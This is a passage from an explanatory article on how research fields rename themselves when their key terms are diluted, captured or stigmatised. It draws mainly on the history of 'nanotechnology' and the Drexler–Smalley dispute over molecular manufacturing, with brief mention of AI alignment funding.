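# How research fields rename themselves when their key terms are diluted or captured

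## What a field's name does, and how a field can lose it

A research field's name is the word or phrase that funders, journals, universities and researchers use to group a body of work, such as "molecular biology", "nanotechnology" or "artificial intelligence". Researchers sometimes drop a name, qualify it or split it, usually because other people have stretched its meaning, taken it over or brought it into disrepute. This happened to nanotechnology around 2000 and has happened to artificial intelligence (AI) more than once. People who study the dangers and ethics of AI are now arguing over the names of their own fields.

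### What the name is for

Most people who make decisions about research read only a little of it. A funding official with several hundred proposals, an editor deciding whether a manuscript belongs in the journal, and a student looking for a doctoral supervisor all rely on a field's name, at least at first. So do potential allies, such as a charity or ministry that wants to support "ageing research" and has to find out who does it.

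A recent example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). "Alignment" roughly means making an AI system pursue what people want from it, though researchers disagree about whose wants count. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited funding to research that contributes to "AI alignment and control", where control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Because that description is still broad, AISI's *Our priority research areas* required each project to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they may attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. A study of biased hiring software would probably have addressed neither question, even if its author considered it alignment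 work.

The same call also drew in outsiders. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the notice on the government's grants website, welcomed researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". AISI counted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced a first 60 grantees, with £27 million available in total. A game theorist who had never used the word "alignment" now had a good reason to use it. The figures don't show how many applicants came for the topic and how many for the money, because the call tied the funding to the word. The same difficulty comes up in nearly every case of renaming.

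### How an umbrella term forms

Some field names carry a promise as well as describing a subject, and these are the ones people fight over. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) calls them umbrella terms, names that group varied research under one promise to funders and the public. Chemists were already using such a name in the 1910s and 1920s, when they presented "colloid science" as the study of a fourth phase of matter and the key to living things, but their audience was mostly other scientists. Since about the 1970s, governments have increasingly paid for "strategic research", basic research they expect to help with practical problems later, so a new field's name now has to appeal to government funders as well as scientists.

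According to Rip and Voß, an umbrella term begins as a fragile proposal. Somebody groups scattered lines of work together and links them to a public problem or opportunity. They call this a "sales proposal", and it persuades mostly through its choice of words. "Sustainable development" had been a political phrase since a United Nations commission promoted it in 1987, and in 2001 a group of researchers declared a new "sustainability science" to go with it. It competed with "global change research" and "earth system science", which other groups were already offering to much the same ministries. Scientists do not always move first, since policy makers also look for fields that they can connect to a public interest, and sometimes help to create them.

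A proposed name for a field takes hold when scientists can use it to offer their research and officials can use it to justify funding. Rip and Voß call this "clinching". For nanotechnology, it happened conspicuously in 2000, when the United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative. Sustainability research had only smaller, local clinchings, and by 2013 no single name had prevailed.

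Then the term attracts money and institutions. "Sustainability science" got a journal in 2006, and research centres devoted to sustainability opened in Stockholm in 2007 and Potsdam in 2009. Training programmes follow, as do disputes about what is inside the field, peripheral to it or outside it. By this stage the term can survive many disappointing results. Rip and Voß cite Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway" of the early 1990s, a phrase that led governments and cities to invest in projects. When the projects failed, officials blamed local bad luck and funded more of them instead of reconsidering the promise.

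The term "nanotechnology" at first gave scientists room to follow their interests, but it became a means of steering them as others began to ask for results. NanoNed, a publicly funded Dutch consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010, could describe its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to frame much of its work around energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed for 15% of the budget to go to research on nanotechnology's possible risks. Rip and Voß argue that once the supply of research and the demand for it have become linked and institutions have formed, researchers either cannot abandon the term or lose something by doing so.

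This description is based on two cases, and nobody could have used it in 1995 to predict which term would win. Rip and Voß admit that a clinching event is recognisable only in retrospect. They also say that they worked in both fields and benefited from the new funding. Still, the sequence helps us understand renaming because it explains why the same researchers may welcome a word and then resent it ten years later.

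### Boundary work

Arguing over what belongs inside a field is called boundary work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, while administrators, funders and editors drew the line every day, putting chemistry in the curriculum and leaving alchemy out. His examples show how flexible these arguments are. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist campaigning for public support, stressed observed and useful facts when comparing science with religion, and abstract theory when comparing it with engineering. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept phrenology (the reading of character from the skull) out of science by insisting that only specialists could judge scientific claims; the phrenologist George Combe replied that anybody could. Gieryn found that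 people argue this way to expand into a rival's territory, to shut out competitors as amateurs or "pseudo" scientists, or to protect their independence by blaming outsiders. All his cases concern science as a whole. He thought the same style of argument would "no doubt" serve specialties within science too, but he did not test this, and the fights over "nanotechnology" and "AI safety" are a fair test of it.

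### Dilution, capture and stigma

A field can lose the use of its name in several ways, and people who complain about a word often run them together.

Dilution happens when a term comes to cover so much work that it no longer picks out what its first users meant. They can go on using it, but a listener learns little from it. Hirsch and Levin (1999), in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, followed a case in management research, where "organizational effectiveness" was once a leading idea. After early excitement, critics asked whether the term measured any one thing. Researchers tried to clarify it by sorting its meanings into types. The concept eventually collapsed, although work on its component parts continued to thrive. Some evidence suggested that "organizational performance" had since replaced "effectiveness", even though the two were nearly identical. Hirsch and Levin describe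 an ongoing contest between "umbrella advocates", who want broad concepts, and "validity police", who want narrow ones. They expect the police to do more damage where a term has no support from practitioners.

Capture happens when a better-placed group takes over a term and its first users lose their say over what it covers. This can happen without the term becoming vaguer. A government programme, for example, may define a word far more precisely than its inventors did, but in a way that excludes them.

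Stigma can make work under a field's name less likely to be funded or believed, even if the name's meaning is clear and the same people still control its use. This happened to "artificial intelligence" during the AI winters, the periods in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s when funding and interest fell.

Dilution, capture and stigma call for different repairs. A tighter definition might rescue a diluted term, but it would not help people whose term a larger group has already defined without them, and it could worsen stigma by making clearer what the doubters are rejecting. One problem often leads to another. A funder can easily redefine a word that has lost its fixed meaning, and the people excluded by the new definition may then be stigmatised as well.

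Relabelling means giving work a different name without changing its content. Researchers can use it to escape stigma by removing a damaging word, but it can also dilute a term when they add it to attract funding. Rip and Voß saw the second kind in sustainability research, where they describe a "grey zone" between dedicated work and ongoing projects that researchers had renamed only to make them eligible for funding. They do not estimate how much of the field lay in that zone, and doing so would be hard because a project can be truly relevant to a topic its researchers have only recently discovered.

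### An invented example

Dilution can happen without anybody wanting it, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose 200 researchers each send one proposal a year to the same funder, for grants of £200,000. An ordinary proposal has a 15% chance of success, while one with a fashionable label, say "adaptive materials", has a 25% chance. The label raises the expected value of an application from £30,000 to £50,000, and the applicant only has to write a new title and a paragraph of justification.

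Suppose each loose use makes the label a little less informative, so that searches turn up irrelevant papers, reviewers misjudge the work they are reading, and students join the wrong group. If this costs each of the 200 researchers £200, the applicant who uses the label loosely gains £20,000 and loses £200, while the other 199 lose £39,800 between them. If all 200 do the same, each gains £20,000 and loses £40,000.

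Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the funder can keep funding 25% of the applicants who use the label. Suppose the budget covers only 30 grants for 200 applicants, a success rate of 15%. If half the applicants use the label and succeed at 25%, they take 25 of the grants and leave five for the 100 who kept their old wording, whose chance drops from 15% to 5%. The more colleagues adopt the label, the more an applicant's chances suffer without it. Once everyone uses it, the success rate is back at 15% and the word means less than it did.

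The harm to the group depends on the £200 figure. If it were less than £100 per use, and the budget grew to match, the researchers would gain as a group. People who promote an umbrella term are more or less betting on this. But under either assumption each applicant does better by using the label, so appeals to restraint are unlikely to work for long.

Dilution occurs when one name covers too many things. *Read My Lips* (2025), an article on the psychology of work, describes a related problem, in which there are too many names for too few things. It argues that adding new "constructs", the named concepts that psychologists set out to measure, is occasionally good, usually bad and "often incentivized", and it proposes a temporary moratorium. In both cases, a researcher is rewarded for using names in a way that confuses everyone.

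### Four responses

Researchers who are losing their field's name can adopt a new one. This option separates them most completely from the old name, but it is also the hardest once journals and grant programs use that name. It may also change very little, as the shift from "effectiveness" to "performance" suggests.

Narrowing or adjusting a term with a qualifier is easier than replacing it. For example, the European Commission began writing "nanosciences and nanotechnologies" in the plural, which Rip and Voß read as a response to the way the singular lumped everything together in debates about risk. A qualified term stays linked to the old word's funding and readership, but also to its bad reputation, so qualifying works better when a term has been diluted than when it has been stigmatized.

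When a field splits, part of it takes a separate name and the rest keeps the old one. The people who leave can define their new term themselves, but they give up some of their claim to whatever the old name still attracts.

The remaining option is to defend the term by continuing to use it in the original sense and telling others that they are misusing it. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, and it works best for people who already have some authority over journals, money or teaching posts, as the Edinburgh anatomists did. Groups whose term has been captured lack that authority almost by definition.

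Sometimes people outside a field can rename it without its researchers' agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". An official term is easier to change than everyday usage, however. More than two months later, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

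The table lists the cases in the order the following sections discuss them. The dates mark when a term was coined, when its meaning or standing shifted, or when a name changed.

| Terms | Dates |
|---|---|
| "nanotechnology"; "molecular manufacturing" | 1974, 1986, 2000 |
| "artificial intelligence" in the AI winters | mid-1970s; from the late 1980s |
| "deep learning"; "artificial general intelligence" | 2000s |
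| "Friendly AI"; "AI safety"; "alignment" | 2000s and 2010s |
| "AI ethics" | from the 2010s |
| "AI Safety Institute"; "AI Security Institute" | 2023, 2025 |
| "Super Intelligence" | 29 September 2026 |

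## How funding spread the word "nanotechnology" over older research

In 1974 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" for machining so precise that a finished surface was accurate to less than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre). A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Some people still used the word in this sense into the 1990s, and manufacturers have since achieved the precision Taniguchi meant.

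Most other people learned the word from Eric Drexler, whose popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described programmable machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, credits Drexler with making the word widely known. Jones, a physicist who worked in the field and advised a British funding agency, warns that his account is personal. He doubts that nanotechnology had a single origin. The physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture about engineering on a tiny scale, with which histories often begin, had little immediate impact, and Feynman never used the word.

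### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The British government had a nanotechnology programme by 1988, but the United States made a larger commitment in January 2000, when President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in a speech at the California Institute of Technology. The initial investment was $500 million. Clinton spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop and quoted Feynman on arranging atoms one by one, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who later took a degree in nanotechnology.

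By 2006 the American nanotechnology budget was over $1 billion a year, according to the physicist Tahan (2006) in *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society*. *Hedging Your Bets*, a study of nanotechnology companies by Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013), reports that American and European funding increased tenfold in about five years. The American figures alone look more like a doubling. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, since before 2000 nobody had much reason to add up government spending on "nanotechnology".

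The official totals are also hard to interpret, because each participating agency sets its own spending and the NNI budget is the sum of what the agencies report as related to nanotechnology. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) calls this sum the "crosscut". An agency can therefore raise the total by starting a new laboratory or by counting existing grants that it hadn't counted before. NASA's latest figures, for example, include work by its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years.

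### A definition by size

Officials used size to decide what counted as nanotechnology. Their definition covers the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and the current version adds that "unique phenomena enable novel applications" at that scale. Anybody with the right microscope can measure a particle's width, but it takes judgement to decide whether the particle does anything new because of its size, and many people left that condition out. One technical executive told Granqvist and colleagues that most people counted anything with features under 100 nanometres, whereas he wanted the important part of the science to happen at that scale.

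A definition of nanotechnology based only on size includes a lot of older research. Chemists could include their work on fullerenes, football-shaped carbon molecules discovered in 1985. Colloid scientists, whose field's name had itself been an umbrella term in the 1920s, could include semiconductor particles whose colour depends on their size. Manufacturers had gradually improved their control over powders such as titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and the resulting sunscreens became early examples of commercial nanotechnology.

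Chip-makers qualified too. In 2004 Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that every transistor the company made was below 100 nanometres, so its investment in nanotechnology was its total investment. He also called the word a "buzzword" that the press and the government had popularised. Tahan thought Intel's transistors should not count, because they were the next step in making circuits smaller and the quantum effects that appeared at that size were a problem for Intel's engineers, not something they used. The American patent office similarly refused to treat an invention as new merely because it was smaller.

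Tahan's more basic objection was that two things in this size range may have nothing else in common. For example, nanometre-sized particles often get past the barrier that keeps many substances out of the brain, and electrons in very small circuits start to show quantum behaviour at about the same scale. Neither fact helps explain the other, but both came to be called "new nanoscale phenomena".

Scientists complained about this openly. Tahan recalled a physics professor asking at a conference in Australia, "Can't we just call it novel-technology?" In *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) described a "dramatic international rebranding" of research on condensed matter, meaning solids and liquids. Twenty years earlier, surface scientists had called the patterns that atoms form spontaneously on a surface "surface reconstructions". By 2005 they were calling them nanowires, nanorods or nanodots whenever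 they could. Moriarty, who worked on such structures, saw the same relabelling in colloid science and in the growth of thin films.

Moriarty and Tahan give clear examples of relabelling, but neither estimates how much of the field was older work with the prefix "nano" added.

### Why scientists accepted the name

Money was an obvious reason to use the name "nanotechnology". Tahan wrote that it helped with funding and attracted students, and that it was in many respects a "cover justification" for spending more on the physical sciences, an increase he favoured. But scientists also had intellectual reasons to want a common name.

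The fields grouped under "nanotechnology" increasingly shared instruments. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented in 1981, and the related atomic force microscope both came out of surface science and spread to many other fields. Older methods could already resolve atoms, but Jones thinks the new microscopes mattered because they produced immediate images and later became fairly cheap. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours. This was new work rather than older research under a new label, although most applications of nanotechnology have since relied on quite different methods.

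Fields could also benefit from being associated with each other, even if nobody changed what they did in the laboratory. Molecular electronics, the attempt to build circuits from single molecules, had attracted several waves of excitement without delivering much. As early as 1992 the physicist John Hopfield complained that it suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". Other fields already had products on the market but sounded dull. Jones argues that the association gave credibility to fields like molecular electronics and glamour to those with products.

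Some researchers were changing their work anyway. Jones says the relabelling "went with the grain" of a shift in the physical sciences from testing theories to making devices that work. He suggests that universities' growing interest in patents and spin-out companies caused this shift. Leading journals published more and more papers whose content he sums up as "we made a nanowidget". If he is right, some research that looked renamed had also changed, for reasons that had little to do with the NNI or the new word.

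Jones thinks that political and cultural forces imposed nanotechnology on scientists more than scientists created it. He rejects the popular story that ordinary scientists simply took an exciting word from Drexler's followers to pay for their own more modest work. The fields grouped under the name kept their own leaders and heroes, and they competed for ownership of the name.

### How the field's boundary widened and then narrowed

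Research by Stine Grodal, a sociologist of organisations, supports Jones on that last point. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) follows five communities from the early 1980s to 2005. She treats futurists and government officials as the core of the field, with scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers on the periphery.

Grodal separates a field's social boundary, roughly who belongs to it, from its symbolic boundary, roughly what its name covers. At first the futurists and officials widened both, because a bigger field brought in more money and cultural standing. These resources attracted the peripheral communities, who claimed membership. Some of them stretched the definition further to make the field grow, which drew in more claimants. Eventually the expansion threatened the core communities' identity and access to resources, so they tried to narrow the definition and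 used the narrower version to challenge people they thought did not belong.

Hirsch and Levin described "umbrella advocates" and "validity police" as rivals. In nanotechnology, the same communities took both roles, a few years apart. They wanted a broad term while they were looking for support and a narrow one once others had arrived to share that support. By then the narrow definition was hard to enforce, because the peripheral communities identified only weakly with nanotechnology and had little reason to care whether its members still fit the definition. The two core communities also stopped being allies, since the officials' programme ended up excluding Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

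Gieryn expected people to draw boundaries inside science as well as around it, and they did so in nanotechnology. But Granqvist and Laurila, who studied the American field from 1986 to 2005, found that scientists had used ideas that a popular movement had already spread. This left the scientists especially exposed to outside intervention, which limited what their boundary work could achieve.

### What companies did with the label

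Companies are a useful test of dilution because an outsider can compare what they call themselves with what they make. Between 2004 and 2006, Granqvist and colleagues interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms in North America and northern Europe, more than three-quarters of which were start-ups. The researchers then used websites, patent reports and other public documents to check whether each firm worked at 1 to 100 nanometres. They found that 31 did and 20 did not.

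Just over a third of the executives claimed the label. A quarter disowned it, sometimes asking directories to remove their firm. Almost 40% hedged, using the word with some audiences and avoiding it with others. The head of Advanced NanoSupply (a pseudonym) used the company's full name when she wanted some excitement and the initials "ANS" when she did not. She said "chemical technology" made people think of a smelly stretch of the New Jersey Turnpike, while "nanotechnology" made them say "cool". But investors who heard "nanotechnology" might assume she had no product.

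Among executives at firms with nanoscale capabilities, 46% claimed the label. At firms without them, 25% claimed it and another 46% hedged, so 71% suggested a connection that their technology did not support. A chi-square test found no significant link between a firm's capabilities and its executives' use of the label. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a test statistic at least as large as the observed 2.56 (with two degrees of freedom) more than a quarter of the time.

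With only 59 people, this is weak evidence that capability made no difference. Executives at capable firms claimed the label nearly twice as often, and a larger sample might have shown that the gap was real. The stronger result is that 61% of all the executives used the label in a way that did not consistently fit their firm's technology. Many of them were playing down a real connection.

Firms hedged their use of the "nano" label even though adopting it often paid. One vice president believed that "investors will invest in everything that has the word 'nano' in it", because none of them wanted to be the one who had turned down a future Intel. Yet he left the word out of his own firm's name to avoid being lumped in with the thirty or forty companies that used the prefix. About half the executives worried that expectations were unrealistic, and a quarter used the word "hype". The founder of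 another firm thought the whole category would fall unless real products appeared quickly. Dilution had raised the risk of stigma, and hedging reduced a firm's exposure by letting it benefit from the label for now and drop it later.

Almost two-thirds of the executives said that investors, consultants or the business press also called their firm a nanotechnology company. The share was nearly the same at firms with nanoscale capabilities (65%) as at firms without them (62%). These are the executives' impressions, but they suggest that outsiders could learn almost nothing about a firm's technology from the label. One chief executive whose products did not meet the official definition kept receiving invitations to speak at nanotechnology conferences. Another interviewee complained that the definition covered everything "from love-making of elephants to ship building".

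The interviews cannot show how common this was across the industry, because the researchers found about two-thirds of the firms through referrals and the rest in nanotechnology directories. An earlier count by Woolley is a better measure. Of 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories, only 298, or about 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities, though the directories may have had good reasons to list some of the others, such as suppliers and advisers.

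### What the name won, and what has become of it

Since 2001 the NNI's reported funding has come to nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026. For 2020 the White House requested just over $1.4 billion, as the legal news service JD Supra reported, and for 2025 it requested a record $2.2 billion, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget*. The request for 2026 was much lower. The National Science and Technology Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

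| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 765 | 762 | 459 |
| Department of Energy | 470 | 448 | 368 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 453 | 404 | 131 |
| Department of War | 374 | 361 | 394 |
| All agencies | 2,248 | 2,122 | 1,449 |

The largest proposed agency cuts are at the National Institutes of Health and the NSF, while the Department of War would spend more. The Council mentions an "overall austere budget environment", and Congress, not the president, decides what agencies receive, so the proposed cuts are weak evidence of how the government views the word "nanotechnology".

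It is just as hard to say how much of the $47 billion was awarded because of the word "nanotechnology". Some of it would have gone to the same chemists and chip engineers under another heading. Agencies do not always mention nanotechnology when they invite small businesses to apply for research awards, so officials have to work out afterwards which awards qualify. Their examples from 2023 include nanosilver water filters, carbon nanotube coatings for telescopes and "novel peptides for controlling invasive pest ants". A peptide can be a nanometre long, but the ant researchers may not have thought of their work as nanotechnology.

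The same doubt applies to claims about the economic return. In *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure*, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared about $40 billion of NNI investment from 2002 to 2022 with nearly $1 trillion in revenue at private nanotechnology companies. The comparison depends on which companies count, and the directories show how generous such lists can be. Still, the NNI made it easier to fund things that no single discipline would have bought for itself, particularly shared laboratories, and the common name probably helped.

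Meanwhile, the word has faded from public use. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* traces a long decline in Google searches for it and notes that successful products rarely carry it. Television makers advertise "quantum dots", which are nanocrystals. Lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient in some Covid-19 vaccines, were injected billions of times, but few people thought of them as nanotechnology. The essay concludes that the word disappeared but the technology did not, which seems broadly right for these products. But it also lists the gene-editing tool CRISPR among the technologies that nanotechnology enabled, so people still stretch the term even though it is less popular.

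In a 2025 review, the National Academies recommended that Congress reauthorise the NNI as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", which would keep the initials but shift the emphasis to shared equipment, staff and facilities. The recommendation was still under consideration in April 2026.

The NSF has already renamed its own network of laboratories, which was called the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure from 2015 to 2025. *National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure (NQNI)* describes the replacement, which will spend $60 million to $100 million over five years on 8 to 16 sites. The NSF now wants sites to support quantum engineering as well, so more than the name has changed, but much of the equipment that makes nanoscale structures also serves quantum research. The NSF also says that it has invested in "nanotechnology infrastructure" for almost 50 years. The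 first of these laboratories would therefore date from the late 1970s, before Drexler had popularised the word, and presumably called their work something else.

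## How Drexler's group lost the word "nanotechnology" and what it called its work afterwards

Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that would build things molecule by molecule, which is much narrower than the government's later definition by size. The American programme that adopted the word left his idea out, and one of the programme's leading scientific advocates said it was impossible. Drexler and his supporters then used a series of other names for it.

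### What Drexler proposed

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and collide, and chemists choose ingredients and conditions that favour the product they want. Drexler proposed a device called an assembler, which would bring molecules together mechanically, so that its operator could decide which ones reacted and where. He called this mechanosynthesis. His first paper on the idea, in 1981, drew heavily on biology, since ribosomes in living cells already build proteins one amino acid at a time.

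In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed assemblers that could copy themselves. One assembler could make almost nothing because it would handle so few molecules, but if it and all its copies kept copying themselves, there would be more than a trillion after 40 rounds. According to the summary of the book in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), Drexler expected this to bring endless riches, much longer lives through cell repair, and colonies in space. But if the copying ran out of control, the machines might consume everything on Earth and leave only "grey goo". He thought the technology was inevitable and hoped that regulation could prevent the disaster.

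*Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on Drexler's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a factory that could fit on a desk. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry molecular parts, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. Drexler argued that a moving part a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, so shrinking the parts would raise the factory's output for its weight by the same factor. The factory could build another factory, but it would contain no free-roaming replicators. The design rested on theory and calculation, and nobody has built such a factory.

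Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to spread these ideas. Its conferences grew from a small invitation-only meeting in 1989 to one with more than 500 people in 2001. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, gave keynote talks in 1995 and 1997. He later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* had led him to work in nanotechnology.

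### How grey goo became a liability

Scientists began using the word in another sense almost immediately. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement at 0.1 to 100 nanometres. By 1990 Foresight was objecting in its newsletter to this "broader, British meaning".

The disagreement mattered little until the late 1990s, when a lot of research funding was at stake. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the budget for biomedical research was on course to double while physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that the NNI was one way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences. Scientists campaigning for it borrowed some of the futurists' utopian language, and one physicist recalled colleagues hyping the field "way beyond Drexler". But they could not easily promise the benefits the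 futurists described without also raising the dangers, since both came from the same imagined machines.

In April 2000, three months after Clinton announced the NNI, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned of the dangers of such technology. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then depicted swarms of predatory nanorobots. *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that members of the House Science Committee debated grey goo while revising a nanotechnology bill that year. Two of them wanted to set aside 5% of research funds for social and ethical questions, which would have been about $120 million of the $2.4 billion the bill authorised over three years.

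In the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the risk to public support, telling the House that fears about safety had already hurt nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. He wanted to study the risks openly, while Smalley responded to public fear by arguing that the most frightening machine could never exist.

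### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), a *Scientific American* article whose subtitle gave "never" as the answer to how soon nanorobots would arrive. He imagined an assembler with fingers that placed atoms one at a time. The assembler would need many fingers because a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger carrying it.

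In April 2003 Drexler replied with an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed it that December with three more letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler protested that none of his proposals contained "Smalley fingers". He wrote that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, not single atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes showed this could be done without fingers.

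Smalley thought the same objection applied to larger building blocks, and he asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that depended on them could not make anything that water destroys, nor could it make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had found that was as precise as enzymes but did not need water.

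Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask, and keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to make. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that guiding the reaction would take a large, carefully arranged group of surrounding atoms, which would in effect be an enzyme and so need a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work mechanically.

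Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had refuted a machine Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about the list of reactions was much harder to answer, and Drexler could offer only general principles and calculations. Smalley then weakened his point by claiming that, because Drexler had not provided a working strategy, he implicitly agreed that the idea could not work.

Drexler and Smalley may also have been asking for different kinds of proof. Drexler wanted people to judge a whole engineering system, while Smalley wanted to see a particular reaction work. *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004) introduced a special issue of the journal *Techné* in which Otávio Bueno asked whether the debate was a case of incommensurability, where two sides lack the shared standards needed to settle a dispute.

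Much of the correspondence was about public opinion. Baum reported that Smalley thought speculation about nanotechnology's dangers threatened support for it. Smalley described reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false reassurance would fail and expose Smalley's colleagues to a "destructive backlash". He also saw his warnings as a reason to spend more on research, because a country that neglected molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally.

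Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the debate between Smalley and Drexler as part of a political negotiation over whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it. The choice of venues supports this reading, because the two argued in magazines and on a website, where industry and officials could follow, rather than in the research journals where chemists normally settle disputes about reactions.

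### The study that Congress reworded

In April 2003 Peterson described the benefits of molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee. In May the committee sent the House of Representatives a bill, *H.R. 766*, that included a "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". Reviewers would examine the current technology, identify the main barriers and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they would estimate when it might become possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

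President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the cover date of the magazine issue that carried the Drexler–Smalley letters. The House bill had called for a study of "the technical feasibility of the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". The final act has almost the same sentence, but it calls for a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for that manufacture and omits the four tasks.

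In self-assembly, parts come together without any machine to position them, as water molecules do when they form an ice crystal. Chemists were already using the process every day, so Congress had ordered a study of something nobody doubted. It also kept a separate study of safety guidelines for self-replicating machines, but did not ask whether anyone could build them.

Rawstern (2003) collected statements from both sides in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, recalled that its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House's study was a problem. They wanted the government to focus on technologies with demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so. Mark Modzelewski, the group's executive director, said that neither Congress nor the "legitimate scientific community"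 was interested in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He later ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, although Tinker's account describes ordinary lobbying to remove it.

Lobbyists like to take credit, and negotiators may already have been willing to drop the manufacturing study without pressure from the Alliance. The American Institute of Physics noted that the House bill included the manufacturing and safety studies, while the Senate bill instead set up two research centres. Negotiators could have dropped the manufacturing study because the Senate had not asked for it. But they kept a study and changed its subject, which is harder to explain as routine bargaining.

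The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. None of it was specifically for molecular manufacturing.

### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council carried out the study and published its findings as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The committee quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices. It then considered whether people could build complex systems with molecular precision, a question Congress had not asked.

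Self-assembly alone would not be enough for that, because it cannot correct errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong place, an object with a thousand parts will almost always come out right, but one with a million parts will contain at least one error about 63% of the time. Large products would need some form of control or correction, and Drexler's factories were one proposal for providing it.

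The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. It quoted *Nanosystems*, in which he described his work as an analysis of "as-yet unrealizable devices". This put the work outside both mainstream science and mainstream engineering, and the committee compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. Nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such a factory, and the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The committee thought it most appropriate to fund researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

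Both sides could cite the committee's findings in their favor. Drexler's summary was that the physics was sound and that research in this direction deserved support. Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, called that fair, but I would add the committee's remark that most nanoscale scientists thought it too early to predict what such systems could do. Keiper wrote around January 2010 that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for.

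### From "molecular nanotechnology" to "atomically precise manufacturing"

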